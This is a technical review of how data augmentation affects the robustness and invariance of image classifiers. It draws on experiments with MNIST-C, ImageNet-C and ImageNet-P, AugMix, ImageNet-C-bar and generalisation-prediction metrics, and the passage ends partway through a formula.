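Two transformations that look alike to a person can be unrelated for a network. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted ImageNet photographs, grouped into 16 everyday classes such as dog, car and chair. They trained some networks on a single type of distortion, and used the same distortion strengths in training and testing.

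These networks consistently outperformed people on the distortion they were trained on but generalised extremely poorly to others. In the most striking case, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fell to chance accuracy (1/16, or 6.25%) on uniform noise, which makes every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. Training on uniform noise didn't produce robustness to salt-and-pepper noise either.

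The human results show that the task was possible. Observers saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and had never encountered many of these distortions. They still did better than three standard networks on every distortion except minor colour changes, where people and networks performed similarly. However, people have a lifetime of experience with rain, fog and poor light, so the observers were not untrained.

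Researchers still use these networks as a reference. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares human errors with those of several groups of models, including networks trained on either one distortion or a mixture, each tested on every distortion.

Training on one distortion prepares a classifier much more narrowly than training on a policy with a dozen operations. A closer analogue of such a policy is the leave-one-out experiment in *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019). They took a small convolutional network that already recognised handwritten digits, continued training it on 30 of 31 corruptions, and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, whereas it reached 98.0% when the training included all 31.

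The average conceals gains and losses on individual corruptions.

| Corruption in the test | Clean training | Trained on the other 30 | Trained on this one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translate | 56.33% | 87.39% | 99.07% |
| Canny edges (outlines only) | 67.17% | 73.98% | 99.11% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 96.57% | 99.29% |
| Rotate | 93.73% | 94.33% | 99.13% |
| Brightness | 97.32% | 94.99% | 99.33% |
| Scale | 96.01% | 85.40% | 99.39% |
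| Stripe | 91.47% | 75.36% | 99.28% |

Translation accounts for the largest gain by far, probably because shearing, rotating and stretching a digit also move parts of it. Of the 15 corruptions for which Mu and Gilmer give separate figures, training on the others helped with nine and hurt with six. Excluding translation, the average change was a loss of 0.6 points.

The stripe corruption inverts the pixel values in a vertical band through the middle of the digit. Accuracy on it fell by 16 points, even though the training set included a corruption that inverts the whole picture. Results from one network don't show how common such losses are, but a tester can't assume that training on Invert or Solarize helps with every other change that makes dark areas light.

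Mu and Gilmer conclude that a benchmark for unfamiliar images is no longer meaningful once developers train on its corruptions. The same reasoning applies to a transformed test set. In the last column above, accuracy stays within a point of 99% for all seven corruptions, including those on which the network does poorly without training on them directly. High accuracy on transformations used in training therefore predicts very little about accuracy on others.

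In *InAugment*, Arar, Shamir and Bermano (2021) tested a ResNet-50 trained with AutoAugment on smaller objects, a change that none of AutoAugment's operations makes. They added a blurred border of 64, 128, 256 or 512 pixels to every side of the ImageNet validation pictures, so the usual resizing made the photograph smaller within the frame. The widest border shrinks a photograph 375 pixels high by a factor of (375 + 2 × 512) / 375, or about 3.7.

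The network scored 77.6% on ordinary pictures, but its accuracy fell sharply with the widest borders. Its training had included random crops, which change the size of objects, but stretching a crop to fill the frame makes an object larger, so the network got little training on small ones. InAugment copies patches of a picture, resizes them and pastes them back at random. When Arar and colleagues added it to AutoAugment, the network kept noticeably more of its accuracy at small scales.

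Arar and colleagues did not include a network trained without AutoAugment, so their comparison can't show whether the policy made scale invariance better or worse. It does show that a network trained with AutoAugment can perform well and still have a severe weakness outside the policy's list of operations. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the object became too small to recognise in a few pictures. Borders themselves can also mislead a network. When the borders were black instead, the AutoAugment network tended to label the pictures "television".

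Training on one transformation sometimes helps a classifier handle another. Geiping and colleagues took one photograph from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, trained on rotated copies, and tested on the same ten photographs at other angles. Adding flipped copies to the training set helped, and adding cropped copies helped a great deal, even though no rotation can produce a mirror image or a crop, so the test contained neither. The gain was also large on rotated copies of other CIFAR-10 photographs.

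These networks had also trained on rotated pictures, so the crops improved an invariance that was already part of the training rather than creating it. The same two operations, flips and crops, helped less in another experiment. Geiping and colleagues measure the value of an augmentation by how many real pictures a network without augmentation would need to reach the same accuracy. With 48,000 training pictures, flips and crops were worth 3.8 times as much data on ordinary test pictures. On pictures with blur, noise and similar corruptions, the network did only as well as one trained without augmentation on a quarter of the data. That ratio may exaggerate the harm, because more ordinary pictures hardly help with such corruptions, so a small loss of accuracy can look like a large loss of data.

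### Rare classes learn less invariance

A network can be invariant to a transformation for some classes and sensitive to it for others, even if the transformation affects them all in the same way. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, using training sets with very unequal class sizes. Each set had 7,864 images, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They built 30 sets for each type of transformation and randomly reassigned the class sizes each time, so that a large class was not always an easy one.

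Within a set, every training picture received one random transformation of the same kind (rotation, background brightness or stroke thickness). A network that had learned the general rule "ignore the angle" should apply it to all 49 characters. To check this, they measured how much the class probabilities changed when a held-out picture was transformed, using

eKLD = average of Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

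where p holds the probabilities for the original, q those for the altered copy, and k runs over the classes. The average covers many pictures and transformations, and 0 means perfect invariance. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this measure has no upper limit and depends on the order of the two pictures. A change from 95% "dog" to 55% gives 0.41, and a change from 55% to 95% gives 0.69.

Invariance to all three transformations was steadily lower for smaller classes. Showing the rare classes more often late in training helped somewhat, but the pattern remained. For a class with five images, the extra showings repeat the same five images at the same five angles.

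Rare classes have fewer different handwritten examples than common ones, as well as less variety in angle. Zhou and colleagues therefore built datasets in which every class had the same number of original characters, and larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies of them. The trend was the same. This rules out a shortage of handwriting samples as the explanation, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of variety, because large classes still had more training pictures in total.

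Their remedy, Generative Invariance Transfer, supports the same conclusion. A second network learns from the whole dataset, without class labels, how images tend to vary, then generates new variants of images from the rare classes. For comparison, they also trained with unlimited fresh samples of the true transformation. These accuracies are averaged across classes, with each class counting equally.

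| Training, with extra sampling of rare classes | Background brightness | Stroke thickness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further augmentation | 42.21% | 39.48% |
| Learned variants | 49.99% | 49.18% |
| True transformation | 44.22% | 53.55% |

The learned variants made invariance more even across classes, though they could reduce it for the largest classes. For background brightness, they worked better than the true transformation, perhaps because the second network had also learned natural variation in the handwriting. They raised accuracy from 64.45% to 75.19% on German traffic signs but gave no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 8,142 classes.

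A pooled score can hide such differences. Suppose prediction agreement is 95% for the largest class and 60% for each of the other 48. If the test set has the same class proportions as the training set, the largest class supplies 61% of the pictures and overall agreement is 81.5%. If all classes are equally common in the test set, overall agreement is 60.7%. A tester can avoid hiding the differences by grouping classes by their number of training pictures and reporting a score for each group.

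### Practice that the photographs already provide

Training photographs contain variation of their own, so a network can practise on a nuisance without any augmentation. Bouchacourt and colleagues tried to measure how much of a network's invariance comes from this source. For a picture x and a transformation T, they compared the features f(x) and f(T(x)):

invariance = (b − d(f(x), f(T(x)))) / b,

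where d is the distance between two sets of features and b is the distance between the features of one random picture and those of another after transformation. A score of 1 means that the features did not change. A score of 0 means that the picture and its altered copy are as far apart as two unrelated pictures.

One study compared untrained versions of ResNet18 and a vision transformer with versions trained on ImageNet, either without augmentation or with random crops and flips. Training increased invariance to shifts and colour changes but reduced invariance to rotation and shear. Adding crops and flips made the models slightly more invariant to shifts and barely more invariant to zooming, with mixed effects on the other transformations. The transformer was slightly more invariant to shifts than the convolutional network. The study concluded that invariance comes mainly from the data and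 that augmentation increases it only slightly.

They then looked for the variation in ImageNet that could have taught the network this, using AutoAugment's operations as a set of candidates. Two photographs of dogs may differ because one is darker. If so, brightening the dark one should make their features more similar. For two pictures x₁ and x₂ of the same class, they calculated

change = [sim(f(x₁), f(T(x₂))) − sim(f(x₁), f(x₂))] / sim(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

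where sim is the similarity of the features. An increase from 0.50 to 0.52 is a change of 4%. They averaged this over many pairs for every operation and magnitude, and for pairs of operations like those in AutoAugment's sub-policies.

No operation or pair of operations increased similarity in all classes. The best single operation overall produced an average change of only 0.02%, compared with 3.36% when each class could have its own best operation. In 78% of cases, the best operation altered colour or tone, and in 22% it altered geometry. Among geometric operations alone, leaving the image unchanged was best for 64% of classes. Similar classes tended to have similar best operations, such as rotation for velvet, wool and other textiles, which makes sense because cloth has no natural way up.

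During training, the network was also more likely to become more invariant to operations that ranked among the top five for a class. This fits the idea that networks learn to ignore whatever varies within a class. The 3.36% is probably too high, however, because picking the best of many operations for each class also picks up chance differences. The search also depends on a trained network's features. If the network already ignores a type of variation completely, undoing that variation doesn't change the features, so the search can't find it. The search used a network trained without augmentation to reduce this problem.

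Gunasekar found that basic crops almost removed the effect of shifts, which seems to contradict the claim that augmentation matters little. The training pictures probably explain the difference. Gunasekar placed every photograph in the same position on the canvas, so nearly all the variation in position during training came from crops. In ImageNet, objects already appear in many positions. Gunasekar also found that accuracy fell more gradually with shifts on TinyImageNet, where positions vary more, than on CIFAR. Bouchacourt and colleagues measured the effect of crops and flips only. A full AutoAugment policy could have a larger effect on invariance, because it includes rotations and inversions that are rare in photographs.

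Augmentation can also improve accuracy in ways other than increasing invariance. In Bouchacourt and colleagues' experiments, training with random crops made ResNet18 more accurate but hardly changed its invariance scores. Geiping and colleagues separated the two effects using networks that give a picture and its mirror image the same answer by design. With small and medium training sets, an ordinary network trained with random flips was more accurate than the invariant networks, which caught up only as the number of pictures grew. The invariant networks already treated mirror images identically, so the ordinary network's advantage must have come from something other than invariance. Geiping and colleagues attribute it to the extra randomness in training, which leads to solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights.

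So networks in the grid's row without augmentation still get practice from natural variation in their training photographs. A network there may handle brightness well because its training pictures came from both sunny and dark places, and the same training recipe could fail if all those pictures came from a single studio. To interpret the row, an experimenter needs to know how much the training pictures vary in the property under test, and whether they vary in every class.

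## How these tests relate to common-corruption benchmarks

MNIST-C belongs to a family of corrupted test sets, the best known of which is ImageNet-C. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) chose ImageNet-C's alterations for testing and discouraged developers from training on them, whereas AutoAugment's operations come from a training recipe.

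### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

A common corruption is a synthetic version of the damage that pictures often suffer in ordinary use. ImageNet-C has 15, in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | poor light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
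| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | lighting conditions, local stretching, enlargement, compression |

Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the 50,000-picture ImageNet validation set. Some corruptions also vary at random within a severity. For example, each picture gets its own fog pattern. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with added noise also has slight compression damage. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to the CIFAR-10 test pictures.

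Severity 3 of fog may be much harder than severity 3 of brightness, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, and AlexNet's mCE is 100%. The relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rates on the corrupted images, so the numerator of each corruption error becomes the network's accuracy drop summed over the five severities.

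The two scores can give very different impressions of the same classifier. Suppose a classifier's error rate rises from 24% on clean pictures to an average of 60% in fog, and AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 80%. The classifier's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, but its relative corruption error is 36/36.5, or 99%. It makes a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet in fog, but its error rate rises by almost as much.

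Real networks showed the same pattern. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that higher clean accuracy explains most of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet. Larger and newer designs did better on both scores. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

Like other accuracy-based scores, the mCE measures invariance indirectly at best. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define perturbation robustness, which is prediction agreement averaged over a set of small changes.

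To measure it, they built ImageNet-P, in which every validation picture starts several sequences of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time, and in another it slowly brightens. The ten perturbations are Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scale. For each one,

flip probability = (neighbouring frames with different answers) / (all pairs of neighbouring frames).

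A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten perturbations. ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on the scale sequences, so its answer changed more than four times in every 30 steps on average.

Comparing neighbouring frames measures how often a classifier's prediction changes from one frame to the next, which can understate how often later predictions differ from the first. Suppose a classifier calls the first of 31 frames "dog" and the other 30 "wolf". Its prediction flips once in 30 steps, a flip probability of 3.3%, but it disagrees with its original prediction on every altered frame. Noise sequences avoid this problem because the formula compares each of their frames with the clean picture. It does so because the frames in these sequences don't build on one another.

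Accuracy on corrupted images and stability of predictions don't always improve together. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 made it more accurate on corrupted images but made its predictions less stable across the image sequences.

### What each test set covers

| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-P | AutoAugment set, ImageNet policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | noise, blur, weather, digital damage | noise, blur, snow, brightness, geometry | mostly colour and tone, some rotation |
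| Strength | five severities for each corruption | small steps in a sequence | fixed for each place in the policy |
| Pictures | published, the same for everyone | published, the same for everyone | a new random draw for each tester |
| Combinations | one corruption at a time | one perturbation at a time | up to two operations in succession |
| Usual score | mean corruption error | mean flip rate | accuracy drop or agreement |
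| Original purpose | testing | testing | training |

AutoAugment's list of operations and ImageNet-C have two names in common, contrast and brightness. Not every AutoAugment policy uses both, and the published ImageNet policy uses Contrast but not Brightness. AutoAugment has no noise or weather operations, and its closest operation to blur is Sharpness, which softens a picture slightly at settings below 1. Rotation and translation appear in ImageNet-P but not in ImageNet-C, although ImageNet-C's elastic corruption moves small regions of the picture.

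Some operations also overlap despite having different names. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a local form of histogram equalisation, which evens out brightness levels region by region, to images and briefly retrained ResNet-50 on the results. Its mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%. Equalize, the most common operation in AutoAugment's ImageNet policy, does something similar to the whole image at once. Training with that policy may therefore help a network somewhat with fog and low contrast, even if its developer removed the Contrast operation.

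### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

Hendrycks and Dietterich allow standard cropping and mirroring in training, though they acknowledge that cropping overlaps with translation. They also supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that developers can check their progress without using the main 15.

Later researchers have mostly dealt with the overlap between training augmentations and benchmark corruptions by deleting operations from the training policy. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) started from AutoAugment's operations, removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, and used no noise or blur operations.

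1. Make three altered copies, each with a chain of one to three random operations.
2. Blend the three copies with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original picture, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the process to get a second mixture, and penalise the network for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its outputs for the original and the two mixtures.

They applied the same deletions to AutoAugment and call the result AutoAugment*. The ImageNet columns are for ResNet-50, and the last column is an average over four network designs. Lower numbers are better in every column.

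| Training | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-P, mean flip rate | Flip rate, rotation | Flip rate, translation | CIFAR-10-C, error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 80.6% | 57.2% | 53% | 43% | 29.0% |
| AutoAugment* | 72.7% | 51.7% | 44% | 40% | 26.0% |
| AugMix | 68.4% | 37.4% | 32% | 25% | 12.5% |

AutoAugment still helped after its contrast and brightness operations were deleted, so training on them can't be the whole reason for its benefit. Its flip rate fell by 9 points for rotation but only 3 for translation. We would expect this difference if Hendrycks and colleagues began with the published ImageNet policy, which rotates images but never translates them.

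On CIFAR-10-C, the variety of augmentations seems to matter more than AutoAugment's learned choices. One network had an error rate of 23.9% with AutoAugment* but 17.0% with random policies. On ImageNet-C, random policies did worse than the learned one, with an mCE of 76.1%.

Researchers can also address the overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions during evaluation. *NoisyMix* (2022), whose method trains with added noise, reports ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P scores both with and without the noise corruptions. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) lists RandAugment's operations beside the test corruptions so that readers can judge the overlap.

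mCE values are not precise enough to compare across papers. ResNet-50 had a clean error rate of 23.9% in both studies above, yet its mCE was 76.7% in one and 80.6% in the other. This difference is nearly as large as the gap between AutoAugment* and AugMix.

### The frequency account

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) asked why training on one kind of alteration helps with some corruptions and harms others. They compared an ordinary network with one trained with Gaussian noise, one trained on adversarial perturbations, and one trained with AutoAugment, excluding its brightness and contrast operations. The table shows accuracy on their version of CIFAR-10-C.

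| Training | Average of 15 | Impulse noise | Fog | Contrast | Pixelate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 77% | 54% | 90% | 82% | 73% |
| Gaussian noise | 83% | 83% | 72% | 57% | 90% |
| Adversarial | 81% | 69% | 73% | 77% | 85% |
| AutoAugment | 86% | 86% | 95% | 95% | 71% |

AutoAugment had the best average accuracy, 86%, and beat the ordinary network on every corruption except pixelate. That average is not directly comparable with other results because this version of the benchmark has speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. On 12 of the ImageNet-C corruptions, AutoAugment raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 58.8%, slightly above the 57.4% from training with Gaussian noise.

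Their explanation treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. If C(x) is the corrupted version of picture x, and H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, the corruption's high-frequency share is

‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖².

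High frequencies, which carry fine detail, account for a large share of the change that noise and many kinds of blur make to an image, but a small share of the change made by fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues argue that training with Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations teaches a network to rely less on fine detail and more on low frequencies. Such a network should do better on noise and blur but worse on fog and contrast, and this is largely what happened. When they added noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the networks trained in these two ways.

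The frequency account is much less predictive for low-frequency augmentation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the densest, though it should have risen if frequency were all that mattered. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which hold most of the content of natural pictures.

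A corruption benchmark and a transformed test set could give conflicting results for the same network. Yin and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise raised average accuracy on the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions by 6 points but lowered accuracy on contrast by 25. Such training could improve a network's CIFAR-10-C score while making it worse on an AutoAugment test set, whose transformations mostly change colour and tone. Yin and colleagues didn't test this.

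They ran a leave-one-out experiment like Mu and Gilmer's, omitting one corruption from training and using the others at the same severity. Accuracy on the omitted corruption, averaged over the 13 they could test, rose from 76.4% for the ordinary network to 91.9%. On MNIST-C the gain was only 1.3 points. CIFAR-10-C probably shows more transfer because many of its corruptions are similar to others in the set. For example, when Gaussian blur was omitted, training still included defocus blur, and accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 73% to 94%.

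### Different names, similar effects

Even when an operation is left out of training, other operations may reproduce its effect. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) demonstrated this with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one basic operation, and overlaid randomly altered copies of each picture as AugMix does. None of the networks saw motion blur in training, but those trained with geometric operations did much better on it than a network trained on clean pictures. Those trained with colour operations did not improve. The geometric operations helped because several shifted copies of a picture laid over one another look like a blur.

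To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues describe each operation by its effect on a network's features. Let h(x) be the features that an ordinary trained network computes for picture x in its last hidden layer. The description of a transformation t is

f(t) = average over x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

taken over the same 100 pictures every time. Two transformations are similar if their descriptions are close, however different the code behind them.

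An augmentation scheme produces many transformations, so they also needed a distance from a whole scheme to a corruption. The obvious choice is the distance between the two averages, but it failed in a simple trial. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error rate stayed low until the share was almost zero. A few relevant examples were enough. They therefore defined the Minimal Sample Distance (MSD), which uses only the closest augmentation:

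MSD = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where A is a sample of 100,000 transformations from the scheme and f̄(c) is the average description of 100 random versions of corruption c.

They then trained a network with every possible subset of nine basic operations (512 schemes) and compared the MSD with the error rate on each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation, which is 1 when a smaller distance always goes with a lower error rate, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. Schemes that included Solarize were closer to impulse noise, probably because both add bright pixels to the image. AutoAugment was close to contrast, as its operations would suggest, and also to defocus blur.

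The correlation was only 0.27 for brightness and about a third for JPEG compression and pixelation. Mintun and colleagues suspect that brightness varies too much between ordinary pictures for their features to capture it well. Brightness is an awkward exception for anyone applying the measure to AutoAugment, whose policies consist mostly of colour and tone operations. The correlation for contrast was higher, at 0.66.

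### ImageNet-C-bar, a set of dissimilar corruptions

If augmentation methods do well on ImageNet-C because their augmentations resemble its corruptions, they should lose some of their advantage on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar (ImageNet-C̄) to test this.

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns, each at ten severities that left the pictures recognisable.
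2. They drew 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions at five severities each, keeping only sets about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with ordinary augmentation.
3. For each new corruption in a set, they measured the distance to the nearest corruption in ImageNet-C.
4. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance on average.

The final ten corruptions include checkerboards, concentric waves, sparkles and ripples of light seen through water. Mintun and colleagues fixed the procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, so they did not select them to make a particular method fail. They built CIFAR-10-C-bar in the same way. The error rates follow.

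| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 19.4% | 21.0% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 17.0% | 23.8% |

On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to one square of each training picture, beats ordinary training by 8.8 points on the old corruptions but by only 1.1 on the new ones. AutoAugment's advantage shrinks from 3.1 points to 2.0. Five other networks, whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, show no such pattern, and three of them do better on the new set, so it is unlikely that the new corruptions are simply harder.

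AutoAugment's remaining 2-point improvement on ImageNet-C-bar comes almost entirely from two corruptions. One is a noise that resembles impulse noise and perhaps should not have counted as dissimilar. The other is the checkerboard, which hides parts of the picture, and Mintun and colleagues point out that AutoAugment's geometric operations also leave empty areas. Without these two corruptions, AutoAugment's error rate is 57.3%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10-C-bar, however, AutoAugment lowers the error rate on nine of the ten corruptions.

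Researchers in one study deliberately kept contrast and the other AutoAugment operations that overlap with the test corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested the same type of network with those operations removed. Without AutoAugment, the networks in the two studies had almost identical error rates on CIFAR-10-C, 27.0% and 26.9%. AutoAugment reduced the error by 7.6 percentage points with the overlapping operations and by 3.0 without them. Removing the operations thus seems to eliminate more than half of the gain, though part of that loss may come from less variety in training rather than from losing practice on the test corruptions.

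### Consequences for tests built from augmentations

The same problem arises when the test set is made of transformed images. A tester who leaves a family of related operations out of training, as in the rotation grid, should group the operations by their effect on the image. Invert and Solarize belong together, for example, and operations with unrelated names and code may too.

A tester can't dismiss an overlap between training and test operations just because the training policy seldom uses the shared operation, since even rare exposure may matter. An operation that occurs in one of AutoAugment's 25 sub-policies reaches at most 4% of the training pictures, but in the trial with impulse noise, a small share was enough. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a fixed list of AugMix's transformations instead of millions of new ones. About 1,000 random transformations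 worked as well as the full method, and about 100 worked slightly better if they were the closest to the test corruptions.

Mintun and colleagues recommend treating transformations like any other data, with separate ones for training, tuning and the final test. If each corruption counts as one example, ImageNet-C is a tiny dataset of 15 examples, and its four extra corruptions are too similar to the main ones to serve as an independent check. An AutoAugment test set has the same weakness, because its policy draws on at most 16 operations and several of them have similar effects.

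Evaluators can calculate the MSD from the training policy to each test operation and plot the accuracy drop against it. If a network does well only on operations at short distances, it has probably learned their effects and little else. The MSD is unreliable for brightness and similar operations, so for those it would be safer to rely on networks trained without them.

A tester can use both common-corruption benchmarks and augmentation-transformed test sets, since each covers changes that the other lacks. A network that improves on both ImageNet-C and rotated or recoloured pictures has passed a wider test than one that improves on only one of them, provided that it wasn't trained on changes similar to those in either set.

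### Newer results and the flat-minima account

Some recent studies report results on both the original and the dissimilar corruptions, including *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025), which covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They train on a mixture of real and computer-generated images, give some of them the style of paintings, and add TrivialAugment. Their best accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is 93.54%, which leaves little room for improvement. When they compare their method with training on noise, they leave out of the training every type of noise in the test sets. However, TrivialAugment usually includes brightness and contrast operations, so anyone comparing these scores with AugMix's needs to know whether the training kept them.

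Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a more general explanation of why augmentation helps. They argue that a small change to a picture affects the network's output in the same way as some small change to the network's weights. So if the altered training pictures fill a small region around each original, and the network does well on all of them, it must also do well when its weights change slightly. A trained network whose loss stays low under such weight changes sits at a flat minimum, which they argue gives a better mathematical guarantee of performance on new kinds of data.

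This account, unlike the one based on similarity, predicts benefits for corruptions that look nothing like the training operations. To test it, Yoo and Yoon measured how often five methods produce images very close to the original and compared those frequencies with error rates on corrupted images.

| Training | Pictures close to the original | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added method | not applicable | 30.5% | 69.4% |
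| AugMix | many | 15.2% | 69.3% |
| RandAugment | few | 19.7% | 66.9% |
| PixMix | few | 10.6% | 61.5% |
| DeepAugment | none on CIFAR, many on ImageNet | 31.9% | 56.7% |
| StyleAug | almost none | 30.5% | 75.5% |

DeepAugment fits the theory well, since it helps only on the dataset where it produces pictures near the originals. But Yoo and Yoon's figures don't support their further claim that denser coverage brings larger gains. PixMix, which mixes pictures with intricate patterns such as fractals, has sparser coverage than AugMix but lower error rates on both benchmarks. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment produce nearly the same share of close pictures, yet one lowers the error rate by 0.03 points and the other by 12.7.

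The theory also assumes that an augmentation can produce every possible small change to a picture. RandAugment can't, because it has a limited number of operations and strengths, which don't produce most patterns of pixel changes. Yoo and Yoon measured how far the altered pictures were from the originals, but not whether they differed in every direction. The guarantee also includes a term for the difference between the training and test pictures, which is largest when the two can always be told apart. For obvious noise or blur, the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate is therefore 100% or more, which any classifier would meet.

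Their results on the dissimilar corruptions could help to decide between the two accounts. AugMix halved the error rate on CIFAR-10-C and cut it by 79% on CIFAR-10-C-bar, from 8.13% to 1.73%. The larger gain on dissimilar corruptions is the reverse of what Mintun and colleagues found, and it would favour a general benefit over one based on similarity. But 8.13% is far below the 27.1% that Mintun and colleagues measured for ordinary training with the same network design, and 1.73% is lower even than the 4.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for AugMix with that design on clean test pictures. A network should not do better on damaged pictures than on clean ones, so the two studies probably did not measure the same thing.

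## Whether the score predicts performance elsewhere

A tester may care more about how well a classifier will do in ordinary use than about how it handles rotated or recoloured pictures. The tester could use a score from a transformed test set to predict which of several networks is most accurate on ordinary test pictures, to predict which is most accurate on new photographs from another source, or to estimate one network's accuracy on an unlabelled collection. Evidence that the score works for one of these uses is not necessarily evidence that it works for the others.

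### A competition to predict test accuracy

In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) asked entrants to write code that takes a trained network and its training pictures and returns one number. The number should be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap, which is the error rate on unseen pictures minus that on training pictures. The networks got nearly all their training pictures right, so ranking them by gap is almost the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

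The organisers scored entries on pairs of networks. For each pair, V records which network really has the larger gap, and U records which one the entry ranks higher. The score is based on the mutual information between the two,

I = Σ p(U, V) log [p(U, V) / (p(U) p(V))],

calculated within groups of networks that share settings such as depth or learning rate, then averaged over the groups. Without the grouping, an entry could do well just by detecting that deeper networks generalise better. The formula ignores direction, so an entry that ranked every pair backwards would score as well as a perfect one.

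The first runner-up, *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021), was an invariance test that altered training images and compared the network's predictions before and after. If the predicted class stayed the same, the test added a penalty equal to the change in its probability. If the class changed, it added a fixed penalty that depended on the alteration. In the best submission, the fixed penalty was 12 for a flip with extra saturation, 6 for a flip alone, 3 for a filter that leaves only edges, 2 for a crop or an erased rectangle, and 1 for a change in brightness or saturation alone.

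That submission scored 41.8 on the public networks but only 10.6 on the private ones that decided the ranking. A perfect ordering would score 100, and 10.6 corresponds to ordering roughly 69% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The private networks were not harder for every entry, since the winner averaged 16.0 on the two public tasks and 22.9 on the four private ones, based on the per-task figures in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021). Aithal and colleagues set their penalties by trial, so they probably fitted them too closely to the public networks. Also, the networks in two of the private tasks had been trained with AutoAugment's CIFAR-10 policy on half of their examples, so they had already seen similar colour changes.

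### Perturbation response curves

Schiff and colleagues measure accuracy on training images at many strengths of a transformation and call the resulting plot a perturbation response curve. Two networks can have the same accuracy under the strongest transformation even though one network's accuracy fell at much weaker strengths. A test at a single strength would miss this difference.

They reduce each curve to a number, the Gi-score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality. Let a run from 0 at the start of the range of strengths to 1 at the end, and let A(a) be the accuracy at a. The Gi-score takes the running total of A, compares it with that of an ideal network that is always right, and divides the area between the two by the area under the ideal one. This simplifies to

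Gi = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − a)(1 − A(a)) da,

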